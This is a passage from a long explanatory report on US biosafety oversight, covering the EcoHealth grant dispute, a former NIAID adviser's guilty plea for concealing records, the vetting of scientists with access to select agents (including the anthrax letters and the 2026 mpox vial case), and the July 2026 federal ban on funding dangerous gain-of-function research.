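On 19 April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth it was reviewing allegations that the Wuhan institute had released the virus that caused the pandemic. It ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the institute from the grant. Five days later NIH terminated the whole grant "for convenience", citing its own discretion rather than any breach by EcoHealth.

EcoHealth's lawyers appealed in May. On 8 July NIH reinstated the grant, but in the same letter it suspended all work under it, citing reports of serious biosafety problems in Wuhan. The HHS Office of Inspector General later found that NIH had terminated the grant improperly.

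NIH also demanded that EcoHealth arrange for an outside team to inspect the Wuhan laboratory and its records, and in particular to establish whether its staff had possessed SARS-CoV-2 before December 2019. NIH had good reason to ask, but EcoHealth, a New York non-profit, had little hope of persuading a Chinese laboratory to admit foreign inspectors who wanted to know whether it had started a pandemic.

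The suspension covered only this grant. In August 2020 NIH awarded EcoHealth about $7.5 million for a research centre on emerging infectious diseases.

### The late report and the missing notebooks

Lauer (2021), who oversaw NIH's grants to outside institutions, wrote to EcoHealth on 23 July 2021 to ask for the overdue report and for records of the sub-award. EcoHealth submitted the report eleven days later. It said it had started filing the report on NIH's online portal in July 2019, but the inspector general's auditors found no evidence that it had fully uploaded the report then. Even if the portal was at fault, EcoHealth could have asked whether the report had arrived, and NIH could have noticed that it was missing.

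NIH reviewers saw that one of the mouse experiments in the report might have exceeded the tenfold limit. They found no sign that EcoHealth had notified the programme officer, which the condition required. On 26 October EcoHealth replied that NIH was mistaken, because the data came from an experiment already described in the previous year's report. NIH's experts compared the two reports and concluded that they "more likely than not" described different experiments.

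If EcoHealth was right, NIH had had the data since about 2018 and had not objected. The experiment would also have taken place in the year NIH left the condition out of the award notice. This would make NIH look worse, but it would not fully excuse EcoHealth. If the virus did exceed the limit, a figure in an annual report was a poor substitute for immediate notice.

The original laboratory notebooks could have shown whether there was one experiment or two. NIH asked for them on 5 November 2021. EcoHealth replied that it had no copies because the Wuhan scientists had made the records, and that it had forwarded the request. NIH asked again in January 2022, and EcoHealth reported that it had heard nothing further from Wuhan. If NIH's instructions had been followed, the Wuhan institute had by then received no money from the grant for more than 18 months, so threatening to stop payment gave NIH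 little leverage. In August 2022 NIH formally ended the sub-award because the institute had not complied with the award's terms.

EcoHealth and NIH would both have been in a stronger position if they had collected copies of important raw data while the Wuhan institute was still cooperating. NIH could have made such copies a condition of payment.

### The audit and the debarment

The inspector general's audit appeared in January 2023. The auditors relied on NIH's conclusion that EcoHealth should have reported the research immediately, and did not decide for themselves whether the hybrid had exceeded the limit. They criticised EcoHealth for reporting late and for being unable to obtain scientific records from Wuhan. They also found that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on complying with the growth condition, and that better oversight might have allowed NIH to act sooner.

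Under existing policy, NIH staff were supposed to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to refer possible pandemic pathogens for outside review. The auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff in Fauci's institute were doing so. NIH agreed or generally agreed with the recommendations addressed to it. In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed one of the audit's 15 recommendations as open. That recommendation was for NIH to define "immediate" notification, because much of the dispute with EcoHealth had depended on the meaning of "immediate".

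The financial findings were minor by comparison. Auditors reviewed transactions worth about $2.6 million and identified $89,171 in costs that the grants should not have covered. EcoHealth said it had repaid the full amount, though it disagreed with some of the auditors' interpretations.

HHS took more than a year after the audit to act against EcoHealth. It debarred the Wuhan institute first, in September 2023, excluding it from federal grants and contracts. In May 2024 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic published a staff report recommending that EcoHealth be debarred too. Two weeks later HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding from all federal agencies and proposed debarment. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Brad Wenstrup, said that EcoHealth and Daszak should "never again receive a single penny from the U.S. taxpayer" (quoted in the subcommittee's *HHS Suspends Funding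 and Proposes Formal Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance*, 2024).

The subcommittee's Democratic staff also criticized EcoHealth. The title of their report stated that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic but had engaged in "questionable professional conduct", and HHS listed the report among its evidence. HHS suspended Daszak separately on 21 May.

EcoHealth contested the case and in September 2024 proposed a settlement. It dismissed Daszak effective 6 January 2025. HHS officials heard EcoHealth's lawyers on 15 January and issued the *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) two days later, almost three and a half years after the late report arrived. Debarment depends on whether an organisation is responsible enough to receive public money, so HHS did not have to prove a crime or show that the research had harmed anyone.

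### Morens and the private emails

EcoHealth had an ally inside NIH while the agency was questioning it. Morens, a physician, was senior adviser from 2006 to 2022 to Fauci, the director of NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). He briefed Fauci, gathered information from grantees and wrote scientific articles. Prosecutors do not claim that he could award or restore a grant himself. He was a senior insider because he influenced what his superiors and the public learned.

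Two laws should have kept his dealings with EcoHealth on record. Under the Federal Records Act, an official who uses a private account for government business must copy an official account or forward the message to one within 20 days. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. At NIAID, a FOIA officer sent each request to the staff most likely to hold relevant documents and told them to search, so the public depended partly on officials to search their own files honestly.

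The fullest account of what Morens did is the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. David M. Morens* (2026). It does not name "Company #1" or its president, "Co-Conspirator 1", but the grant's title and number are EcoHealth's, and the president's dates in office match Daszak's. The Bureau's *Former Senior Adviser in Fauci's Institute Admits COVID-Records Conspiracy* also identifies them as EcoHealth and Daszak, and notes that prosecutors had not charged Daszak. No court has tested the allegations against him.

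Morens and Co-Conspirator 1 had been writing to each other about the new coronavirus through Morens's NIH account since January 2020. According to the indictment, Morens moved the conversation to Gmail on 25 April, the day after NIH terminated the grant. Co-Conspirator 1 replied, "We'll communicate with you via gmail from now on." In the following months, Morens repeatedly told colleagues that he was avoiding government email because of FOIA requests. In February 2021, he wrote that he had learned from "our foia lady" how to make emails disappear before a search began.

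That last claim should be treated with caution because it implicates a colleague. Morens had written something similar in May 2020, and prosecutors say his account of the FOIA officer's advice then was false. They did not charge a FOIA officer. His deletions may also have achieved little. In October 2021 he discovered that NIH had kept every email he had sent or received since 1998, including any he had deleted. Messages that never reached an NIH account were the most likely to escape a search.

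The private emails also affected NIH's oversight of the grant. Prosecutors allege that in March 2021 Morens, an NIH adviser, edited EcoHealth's reply to two letters in which NIH's deputy director for outside research had asked about the Wuhan laboratory's safety. He suggested saying that the laboratory met international safety standards and that its lead staff had trained in the United States. EcoHealth sent the reply in April with his changes and did not disclose his part in it.

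Prosecutors describe a second case in October 2021, when EcoHealth was preparing its reply about the late report and the mouse experiment. Another alleged conspirator, a professor, relayed Morens's suggestions after a telephone call, including one to explain that NIH's system had "shut you out" when EcoHealth tried to file. In its letter of 26 October, EcoHealth told NIH that the agency had misread the mouse data and, according to the indictment, gave that explanation for the delay. The explanation may have been true, but the NIH officials who had to judge it did not know that a colleague had helped to write it.

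In June 2020 Co-Conspirator 1 also sent two bottles of wine to Morens's home, with a note thanking him for "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". Morens replied that he would now have to "do something to deserve it" and mentioned a scientific commentary. In July he submitted one to a medical journal, arguing that COVID-19 had a natural origin. Co-Conspirator 1 also spoke of a future meal at a Michelin-starred restaurant. Some of these exchanges read like jokes between friends, and Morens may have believed in a natural origin without any encouragement. The law on gratuities still forbids officials to accept something of value for an official act, even one they would have performed anyway.

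If Morens, a senior adviser, thought in 2020 that the termination of EcoHealth's grant was improper, he could have said so openly in a memo to NIH's leadership from his official account. The inspector general later found that the termination had been improper.

### The charges and the plea

A grand jury indicted Morens on five counts on 16 April 2026, and the Justice Department announced the charges on 28 April. One count was for conspiracy, two were for destroying or concealing records to obstruct an investigation or official business, and two were for removing or concealing government records. The last four counts rested on two email exchanges, from April and October 2021. Morens at first pleaded not guilty to all five, as Mealey's *Ex-NIAID Official Accused Of Concealing COVID-Related Emails Pleads Not Guilty* (2026) reported in May.

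On 18 August he pleaded guilty to the conspiracy count, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. According to the Justice Department's statement, reprinted in Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty to Charges*, he admitted that he and others had agreed in writing to hide their correspondence from FOIA requests by using his Gmail account. They used it to exchange non-public NIH information and edits to letters addressed to NIH's leaders. He also admitted conspiring with Co-Conspirator 1 over illegal gratuities. The indictment's more detailed claims remain allegations unless the plea covered them.

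Morens's lawyer, Timothy Belevetz, said in a statement carried by FOX 29's *Former Fauci adviser pleads guilty to concealing COVID records* that his client "has taken responsibility for what he did". The Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026) reported that Judge Paula Xinis was due to sentence Morens on 12 November. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a sentence or a postponement.

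The plea does not establish that Fauci took part in the conduct, and he has said he was unaware of it. His refusal to testify in July 2026 is not evidence that he knew. The indictment contains emails in which Morens offered to pass messages to "Senior NIAID Official 1", whose position matches Fauci's. In one, Morens wrote that this official should "not have anything on the record that could come back to bite". This shows that Morens wanted to protect his superior, but not that his superior asked him to. Morens's descriptions of what colleagues knew are also weak evidence, because prosecutors say he misrepresented the FOIA officer.

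The plea also does not settle where COVID-19 came from, because the charges did not require prosecutors to show which theory was right. When the indictment was announced, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, accused Morens of trying to suppress "alternative theories" about the origin (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic*), but someone can hide emails while defending a true theory.

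The origin of SARS-CoV-2 remains disputed. Many virologists think the virus passed from wild animals to people at Wuhan's Huanan market. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic traces of animals that can catch it. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, however. People who suspect a laboratory accident point out that the Wuhan institute studied and modified related viruses in the same city, and that China has withheld early data and laboratory records. But no public evidence shows that the institute had SARS-CoV-2, or a virus close enough to be its source, before the outbreak. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not supplied.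 American intelligence agencies have disagreed with one another, and in January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence.

### How the concealment came to light

Public-records requests first exposed part of the correspondence. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, filed one in April 2020, and *Science* magazine filed another within a week. By October 2021, releases had begun to include messages that Morens had sent from his NIH account. According to the indictment, Co-Conspirator 1 then circulated about 60 old emails that might become public and admitted that "some slipped through the net". The group kept using the private account. Morens tried to get Gmail off his government phone and computer, and asked that nobody copy in another government employee.

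Morens's conduct became a public issue only through a congressional inquiry. Criticism of him began in 2023, according to Salinas's article in the conservative Daily Wire, *Fauci Adviser Pleads Guilty In COVID Records Case*. He appeared before the House subcommittee on 22 May 2024, a week after HHS suspended EcoHealth. The criminal charges came almost two years later, six years after the move to Gmail.

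In late 2021, NIH was deciding whether to believe EcoHealth about the mouse experiment. The officials involved could have asked Morens to step aside or discounted the letter he had worked on, but only if they had known of his involvement. He left NIAID at the end of 2022.

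## Scientists cleared to handle dangerous pathogens

NIH had no inspectors in Wuhan and no access to the private email account of one of its own advisers. The government has more direct power over American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, and it keeps strangers out of them fairly well. But the FBI concluded that an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. In June 2026, prosecutors accused the head of an NIH research section of smuggling virus samples through an airport.

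### What the select agent programme checks

CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the select agent programme, which covers about 60 pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must register the agent, the rooms that will hold it and the people who will have access. It must also name a "responsible official" to answer for compliance. Registration lasts up to three years. Inspectors visit before it is renewed, and sometimes visit without warning.

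Everyone with access also needs clearance from the FBI, which compares their fingerprints and personal details with criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Congress's list of disqualifying facts includes a conviction or indictment for a serious crime, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution and involvement with a terrorist group. The clearance lasts three years. The check finds only what a court or agency has already recorded, so a scientist with a clean record and a serious grudge would pass.

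The laboratory must keep an inventory of its stored agents, log who enters, get approval before transferring a sample and report any theft, loss or release. Inventories work better for toxins than for living microbes, because a scientist can grow a new culture from a trace of an old one without changing the number of vials in the freezer. An inventory also can't include vials that everyone has forgotten, such as the smallpox samples found on the NIH campus in 2014, decades after somebody stored them. NIH's *Draft Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel Supplement to Appendices E F* reproduces a CDC letter about the joint CDC and FBI investigation of those vials.

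Since 2013 the rules have been stricter for the most dangerous agents, called "Tier 1", which include anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories must assess each person's suitability before and after giving them access, and provide a way for staff to report concerns about colleagues or themselves. The government mostly lets each institution decide how these checks work. A supervisor will often notice when a technician starts behaving oddly, but the people who see a section chief every day are mostly subordinates, who may hesitate to report someone who controls their careers.

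### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American biodefence laboratories used widely, so the FBI had to look for suspects among the experts it was consulting. It spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher whom the Justice Department later cleared. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million, and by then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins.

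Ivins was a microbiologist at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and a leading researcher on anthrax vaccines. He didn't run the institute, but he looked after a flask of purified Ames spores, labelled RMR-1029, and kept the main record of what people took from it. He could work alone at night in the containment rooms. He advised the FBI early in the investigation, and in 2003 he received one of the army's highest awards for civilian staff.

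The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had sent the letters and acted alone. It relied on genetic evidence linking the spores to his flask, a rise in his solitary night work before the mailings, and what investigators saw as attempts to mislead them. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the government's evidence was never tested at trial. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and some former colleagues doubted that he could have made so much dried powder at the institute without anyone noticing.

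The genetic evidence came from a small number of mutant bacteria among the spores. These mutants grew into unusual-looking colonies. The FBI developed tests for four of the mutations and ran them on more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight samples had all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to RMR-1029.

At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed this work and reported in 2011. It found the results consistent with the flask being the source but said it was "not possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about the spores' origin from the science alone. The committee thought the FBI had not sufficiently explored the possibility that similar mutations had arisen independently in another culture. It also found that the flask could not have been the immediate source, so if the spores did come from it,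 somebody had used its contents to grow more.

The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. Even a certain match would have identified only a flask. Prosecutors acknowledged that more than 100 people had access to it or to material from it, but said they had ruled out everyone except Ivins. The case against Ivins personally therefore depends on circumstantial evidence. That evidence is substantial, but no court has ruled on the FBI's conclusion.

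Later reviews found warning signs that did not depend on the genetics. With a federal judge's permission, a panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff examined Ivins's medical records. In its 2011 report, the panel described a long history of psychological disturbance and obsessive behaviour towards women. In 2000 Ivins had told a therapist about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that his history should have barred him from working with anthrax, and that the army could have learned of it by asking for his medical records. The panel knew how the investigation had ended, which makes such signs easier to see.

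Some of Ivins's conduct at work was worrying even to someone without psychiatric training. In December 2001 he suspected that anthrax had contaminated an office area, cleaned it with bleach and did not tell his superiors until the following April. The army investigated, and he kept his access. Today's FBI check would probably not have disqualified him in 2001 either. He had no criminal conviction, and he had seen his therapists voluntarily, which does not count as commitment to an institution.

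### What changed after the letters

Before the 2001 anthrax letters, federal rules applied mainly to laboratories that shipped or received listed agents, so a laboratory that only stored anthrax did not have to register. In 2002 Congress required anyone who possessed the agents to register and made the FBI checks compulsory. Lawmakers worried mostly that terrorists would get into laboratories or obtain samples from them. Ivins continued to work with anthrax under the new system until late 2007.

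Naming Ivins led to a second round of changes. In 2009 the Fort Detrick institute halted most of its work to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials not listed in its database. In July 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous agents and protect them better, which produced the Tier 1 rules.

In 2009, NSABB advised against a compulsory national programme of reliability screening. It found the evidence that screening could identify dangerous insiders too weak to justify the burden on laboratories. Attacks by scientists are so rare that nobody can test a screening method against them. Many scientists have had depression or a bad divorce, and almost none of them will ever hurt anyone. Strict screening might also discourage people from seeking treatment if they feared losing their access. But the Ivins case is a reason to act on specific reports, such as that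 someone planned a poisoning or failed to report a spill. Acting on such reports requires far less prediction than screening does.

### The vials at Detroit airport

Vincent Munster heads the Virus Ecology Section at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a site in Hamilton, Montana, with facilities of the highest biosafety level. On 25 January 2026 he landed in Detroit with Claude Kwe, a research fellow in his section. They had spent nine days in the Republic of Congo during an outbreak there of mpox (formerly monkeypox), a viral disease that causes fever and a painful rash.

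Customs officers selected Kwe for a second inspection and noticed a large plastic case he had put down near Munster. The officers asked whether the two had brought back any samples and were told that the contents were only "diagnostics", according to the criminal complaint as reported by Drew (2026) in *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with 'smuggling' virus*. Munster gave them a French-language list of 40 to 50 items. The FBI alleges that he "adamantly denied" carrying biological materials, as quoted by White (2026) in *Two government virologists smuggled Mpox vials into the U.S*. He also allegedly said that the documents were on his laptop, "but you don't need them. I do this all the time."

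The case held 113 vials in foam coolers, and by June the FBI had tested 20 of them. Seventeen contained deactivated mpox virus, one chickenpox virus and two only human DNA, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, in *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health* (2026). A set of the samples did not grow, and the FBI assessed them as inactivated. Thirteen were clade 1, the branch of the virus that is a select agent when live. The complaint alleges that importing this material required a permit from the Department of Agriculture and a label reading "scientific research specimens".

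On 2 June prosecutors charged both men with conspiring to smuggle the virus into the country and with making false statements to federal officers. They face up to five years in prison. A judge in Montana released them the next day on conditions that included giving up their passports, and ordered them to appear in Michigan on 24 June. In early November, Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026) still described them as charged and presumed innocent. Press coverage since then does not appear to mention an indictment, a plea or a trial date.

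Neither man has given his side publicly. Kwe's lawyer has said only that his client is presumed innocent, and Munster's lawyer did not respond to reporters. In partial defence, several other scientists told KFF Health News that the specimens were probably meant for developing mpox tests (*American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*). Munster's laboratory has published research on using inactivated mpox as a control in such tests, so he might have thought of the vials as diagnostic supplies. That explanation is weaker if officers asked specifically about biological samples and he denied having any, as the FBI alleges. The exact wording of the exchange will matter, and so far only the government's version is public.

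A dozen scientists told KFF Health News that any offence seemed to concern paperwork and that the vials had posed no threat to the public. Air passengers may lawfully carry inactivated viruses, according to the article. Daniel Jernigan, who led CDC's centre for emerging infectious diseases until 2025, said such samples pose zero danger but that travellers must have the paperwork with them. He remembered people being reprimanded for such lapses, but not arrested.

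Documents are required because scientists can be wrong about whether a sample is dead. In 2015 a federal agency discovered that one of its facilities had accidentally sent live anthrax to 194 laboratories in the United States and abroad, according to HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Generally Complied With Federal Requirements*. The facility's staff thought they had killed the spores with radiation.

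Viruses are generally easier to kill than anthrax spores, and Munster had helped to develop the inactivation technique, so he had better reason than most people to think the vials were safe. The FBI's results so far are consistent with that view. But customs officers cannot tell a dead virus from a live one by looking at a vial, so they need a permit or certificate that someone else can verify. If the allegations are true, Munster expected the officers to rely on his expertise instead.

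### What NIH had seen before

On 4 June the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by the Republican Rand Paul, released emails from its own investigation. The committee's *New Documents Show Years of Warnings and Workarounds* describes a pattern of treating transport rules as "negotiable" that goes back at least a decade. Some of the documents support this much more strongly than others.

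In the most relevant exchange, from December 2021, Munster told NIH colleagues that a shipment of the new Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus would soon arrive from Hong Kong, and that his team would arrange it "without the involvement of NIH shipping". He wrote that it was "absolutely critical" for American researchers to get the variant quickly. According to the committee, an NIH official warned him in writing that this could become "a Washington Post moment or congressional inquiry", and added that Munster's laboratory had no approved shipping procedures on file. Munster openly told the officials concerned what he planned, and he had an urgent public health reason for it. The exchange suggests that he regarded using the shipping office as optional, but it does not establish that the shipment broke any law.

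In April 2024 Kwe wrote to an NIH colleague, copying Munster, that they had "just returned from the Congo with DNA from MPOX positive samples". A related request to sequence 35 samples was marked "Yes" on whether they contained or came from a select agent. This fits Munster's alleged remark that he did this all the time, and would mean at least one other person at NIH knew about an earlier trip. However, the men may have had permission on that occasion, and DNA extracted from a virus is not the same as the virus.

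Other items the committee cites are weaker. One is a 2013 package of MERS virus that somebody at NIH mislabelled as "diagnostic, not infectious". Another NIH laboratory sent it to the University of North Carolina, and Munster was only on the list of scientists due to receive the same virus. In a 2022 email, a colleague asked whether Munster had ever recovered his luggage, and he answered, "Nope, so no Congo basin clade for now". The committee infers, plausibly, that the bag held mpox material, but the message does not describe the material's condition or mention what permits he had.

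The record for NIH as a whole is better. After the 2015 anthrax shipments, the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed how NIH prepared and received select agents and found that NIH generally followed the rules.

NIH's leaders may have known more about the trips than they have made public. In its *Letter to Director Bhattacharya* (2026), the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked whether NIH had received any earlier warning about either man, whether anyone there had discussed the importation with them, and on which trips it had allowed them to bring samples home. If managers had approved similar trips for years, the two scientists could argue that they were following normal practice. That argument would help them more against the smuggling charge than against the charge of lying to customs officers.

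### Access after the airport stop

A week before the charges, Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator from Montana, raised a different problem in a letter to the health department's inspector general. He cited a whistleblower's claim that Munster and his associates could "come and go as they pleased" at Rocky Mountain Laboratories on 26 January, the day after the airport stop, and could even enter the highest-containment building. The laboratory restricted access for three people on 27 January, and one of them later got it back. *Sheehy Calls for HHS Investigation into Alleged Misconduct by Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (2026), from the senator's office, contains the letter.

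Nobody has publicly confirmed the whistleblower's account. NIH said it restricted access, secured laboratory spaces and audited the inventory once it learned of the incident, but it gave no date. In July an associate director of the laboratory said both scientists were suspended and barred from the campus. Federal law does not disqualify a scientist for being stopped at an airport, so the immediate decision about Munster's access belonged to the institution where he was a section chief. If the whistleblower's account is accurate, the laboratory took about a day to act, which could be a serious lapse or the time the news took to reach it.

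The letter also mentions two reports of "theft, loss, or release of a pathogen" at the laboratory, which is the official name of a reporting category. Both cases were possible exposures of employees to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, one from a bite through protective equipment and the other from a hole in it. Neither involved theft. The laboratory reported both, as the rules require.

On 15 October, the inspector general announced a review of how NIH vets laboratory employees with access to high-risk pathogens. The announcement mentions concerns in Congress but does not commit the office to examining the events of January, according to Bureaucracy Times. The office is also taking part in the criminal investigation.

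Tougher vetting before hiring might not have made much difference here. Munster had a long public record of work on dangerous viruses, including Ebola, a Tier 1 agent, so he had presumably already passed the strictest checks. In the letter, Sheehy stresses that both men studied abroad and calls for thorough vetting of scientists "with foreign connections", but Ivins was an American who trained in Ohio. The review could achieve more by examining what the laboratory does when a cleared scientist comes under suspicion, as Sheehy also asked, and whether its shipping staff can refuse a section chief's request.

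### The frog embryos

Scientists who see the Munster case as political can point to its timing. The FBI opened its investigation the day after the airport stop, but prosecutors did not file charges until June, after a campaign group had publicised the case and a far-right activist with access to President Trump had demanded to know why the men were not in prison. Laboratory tests and legal review take time, so the delay does not prove political pressure. But the government had recently brought another airport case against a scientist, which collapsed in November.

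Kseniia Petrova, a Russian-born researcher at Harvard Medical School, flew into Boston from France in February 2025 with frog embryo samples in her duffel bag. She said her boss had asked her to collect them. Customs officers stopped her, cancelled her visa and handed her to immigration authorities, who held her in Louisiana. In May, while a federal judge in Vermont was considering whether to release her, prosecutors in Boston charged her with smuggling. A grand jury later added counts of concealing a material fact and making a false statement. She pleaded not guilty and said she had not realised she needed to declare the samples.

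In April 2026 the Vermont court ruled that cancelling her visa had been unlawful. In October a judge in Boston found enough evidence of selective prosecution to let her lawyers see government records on the question. Prosecutors then moved to drop the charges (Raymond, 2026, *US moves to drop smuggling charges against Harvard scientist*). They called her claims "meritless" but said that fighting on "would divert significant time and attention from more substantial federal interests". Judge Leo Sorokin dismissed the case on 4 November.

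The dismissal leaves the main dispute open. A Department of Homeland Security spokesperson said earlier in the year that officers detained Petrova after she lied to them about what she was carrying, but no jury has decided whether she did. The court also did not rule that the government had singled her out. Her lawyers argued that prosecutors seldom bring criminal charges for such conduct and described the embryos as "inert, non-living, non-toxic" (Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Federal judge dismisses case against Russian-born scientist accused of smuggling frog embryos*).

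Customs officers have much better reasons to worry about undeclared vials from an mpox outbreak, like Munster's, than about frog embryos, even if the virus in the vials turns out to be dead. As an experienced section chief who regularly collected samples abroad, Munster would also find it harder to say that he did not know the rules. He and Kwe could still argue selective prosecution, but they would have to show that the government had left other scientists alone after similar conduct and that it chose them for an improper reason. Jernigan's memory of reprimands without arrests might help them with the first point, although perhaps none of those scientists lied to a customs officer.

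## The American funding ban of July 2026

Customs checks and the select agent rules control pathogens that already exist. In July 2026 the US government tried to stop scientists from creating some of the most dangerous pathogens, by refusing to fund the work. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by NIH director Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF). Whether the ban applies to a particular experiment still depends on forecasts, first by the scientist who proposes it and then by staff at the agency that might fund it.

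### The 2024 policy and the executive order

The ban replaced a policy that NIH dropped almost as soon as it took effect. The White House science office had published that policy on 6 May 2024 and given institutions a year to prepare. NIH told its grantees that the policy merged P3CO with the older rules on dual-use research. Institutions and funding agencies would oversee most of the covered work, and a federal department would also review experiments on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential".

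Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new rules would require special review for more studies but were narrower than a proposal from the year before. COGR, an association of research universities, still thought they placed "substantial new burdens" on institutions. Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control since the bird flu papers, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that it was much clearer than the old guidance but that he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky work.

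President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order required agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries, to suspend it everywhere else, and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. Scientists quoted at the time found the order's wording vague and too broad, while Lipsitch supported it cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

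Two days after the order, NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for the research that the order defined (NIH, *Implementation Update*). On 18 June it began ending or suspending existing projects. It gave grantees until 30 June to search their own work for any such research it had missed (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). NIH refused to consider requests for exceptions, which the 2014 pause had allowed, so a scientist whose project met the definition could not argue that it was worth the risk.

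Forty of these projects were still on hold when the new policy appeared, and about half concerned tuberculosis. These figures come from 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a sudden epidemic. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly.

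### How the policy defines banned research

The U.S. Government policy has a two-part test. The research must use a biological agent in a way that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
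5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or restoring an extinct or eradicated agent.

A footnote adds the creation of "mirror" organisms to the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that no living thing would have defences against them, while others think a ban is premature.

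The second part of the test is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm product. Harm from the spread of dangerous knowledge also counts.

Research must meet both parts. Biologists often change which cells a harmless laboratory virus can infect. This matches the fifth outcome, but nobody would expect a harmless virus to overwhelm hospitals. It is therefore mainly the second part that separates dangerous experiments from routine ones. It is also the harder part for a microbiologist to judge, because it requires forecasting how an outbreak would affect a society.

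The policy's definition is wider than the executive order's. The order covered research that was meant to produce one of the outcomes or did produce one, and the policy adds research with a substantial risk of doing so. Scientists can no longer exempt an experiment by saying they hope for a different result. The policy also extends the sixth outcome from people to animals and plants. Galen Cobb of FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, stresses the move away from a limited list of regulated pathogens (Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Under the old dual-use rules, a university could often end its review after checking the list, but now it has to evaluate all its life-science research.

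### "Potential" dangerous research

A separate class, "potential DGOF", covers research that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences for society. The government may fund this research after the new review body examines it. The threshold is the same "non-trivial likelihood" that investigators consider in their attestations, and it excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

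The policy bans government funding for experiments with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but allows those with a "non-trivial" likelihood to go to review. It doesn't define either term with a number. Suppose a virologist estimates a 5% chance that a modified virus will spread more easily. That is arguably more than trivial, and it might also be substantial if the virus could cause a pandemic. Two honest reviewers could agree on the 5% and still disagree about whether the government may fund the experiment.

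The policy's treatment of benefits makes the line even less clear. Its opening states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", yet a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible benefits to medicine against possible harm to society. An investigator developing a vaccine could use the footnote to argue that the project is not DGOF. The drafters may have intended this, since the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but it introduces case-by-case judgement into what looks like a flat ban.

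The policy is also inconsistent about the purpose of review. Potential DGOF research can receive funding, but the applicant must submit a risk mitigation plan to ensure that it does not become DGOF research, which is banned. Yet the policy's glossary states that the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, the glossary rules out potential DGOF research that the rest of the policy allows. Agencies could correct this in their guidance.

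### Work outside the United States

The rules on foreign work are stricter in that they can apply to research that poses no danger. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The director of national intelligence and three cabinet secretaries must draw up the list. 虎嗅网 gives China as an example of an affected country. The rule does not exclude a scientist from a listed country who works in an American laboratory.

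The ban would have ruled out EcoHealth's sub-award in Wuhan, regardless of how anyone judged the experiments. It removes the problem of supervising a laboratory that American officials cannot enter, but it also ends American funding for harmless projects in listed countries, such as work on crop diseases or cancer.

Elsewhere, the head of the funding agency must decide, with help from other agencies, whether a country's controls are adequate for research that might pose a threat. If they are not, the agency may still fund the work after assessing the threat and the laboratory's own ability to supervise the research. The policy doesn't require anyone to visit the laboratory or collect copies of its raw data. NIH could therefore approve a foreign partner based on documents alone and later be unable to obtain the records it needs, as happened with the Wuhan notebooks.

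### A proposal that goes to review

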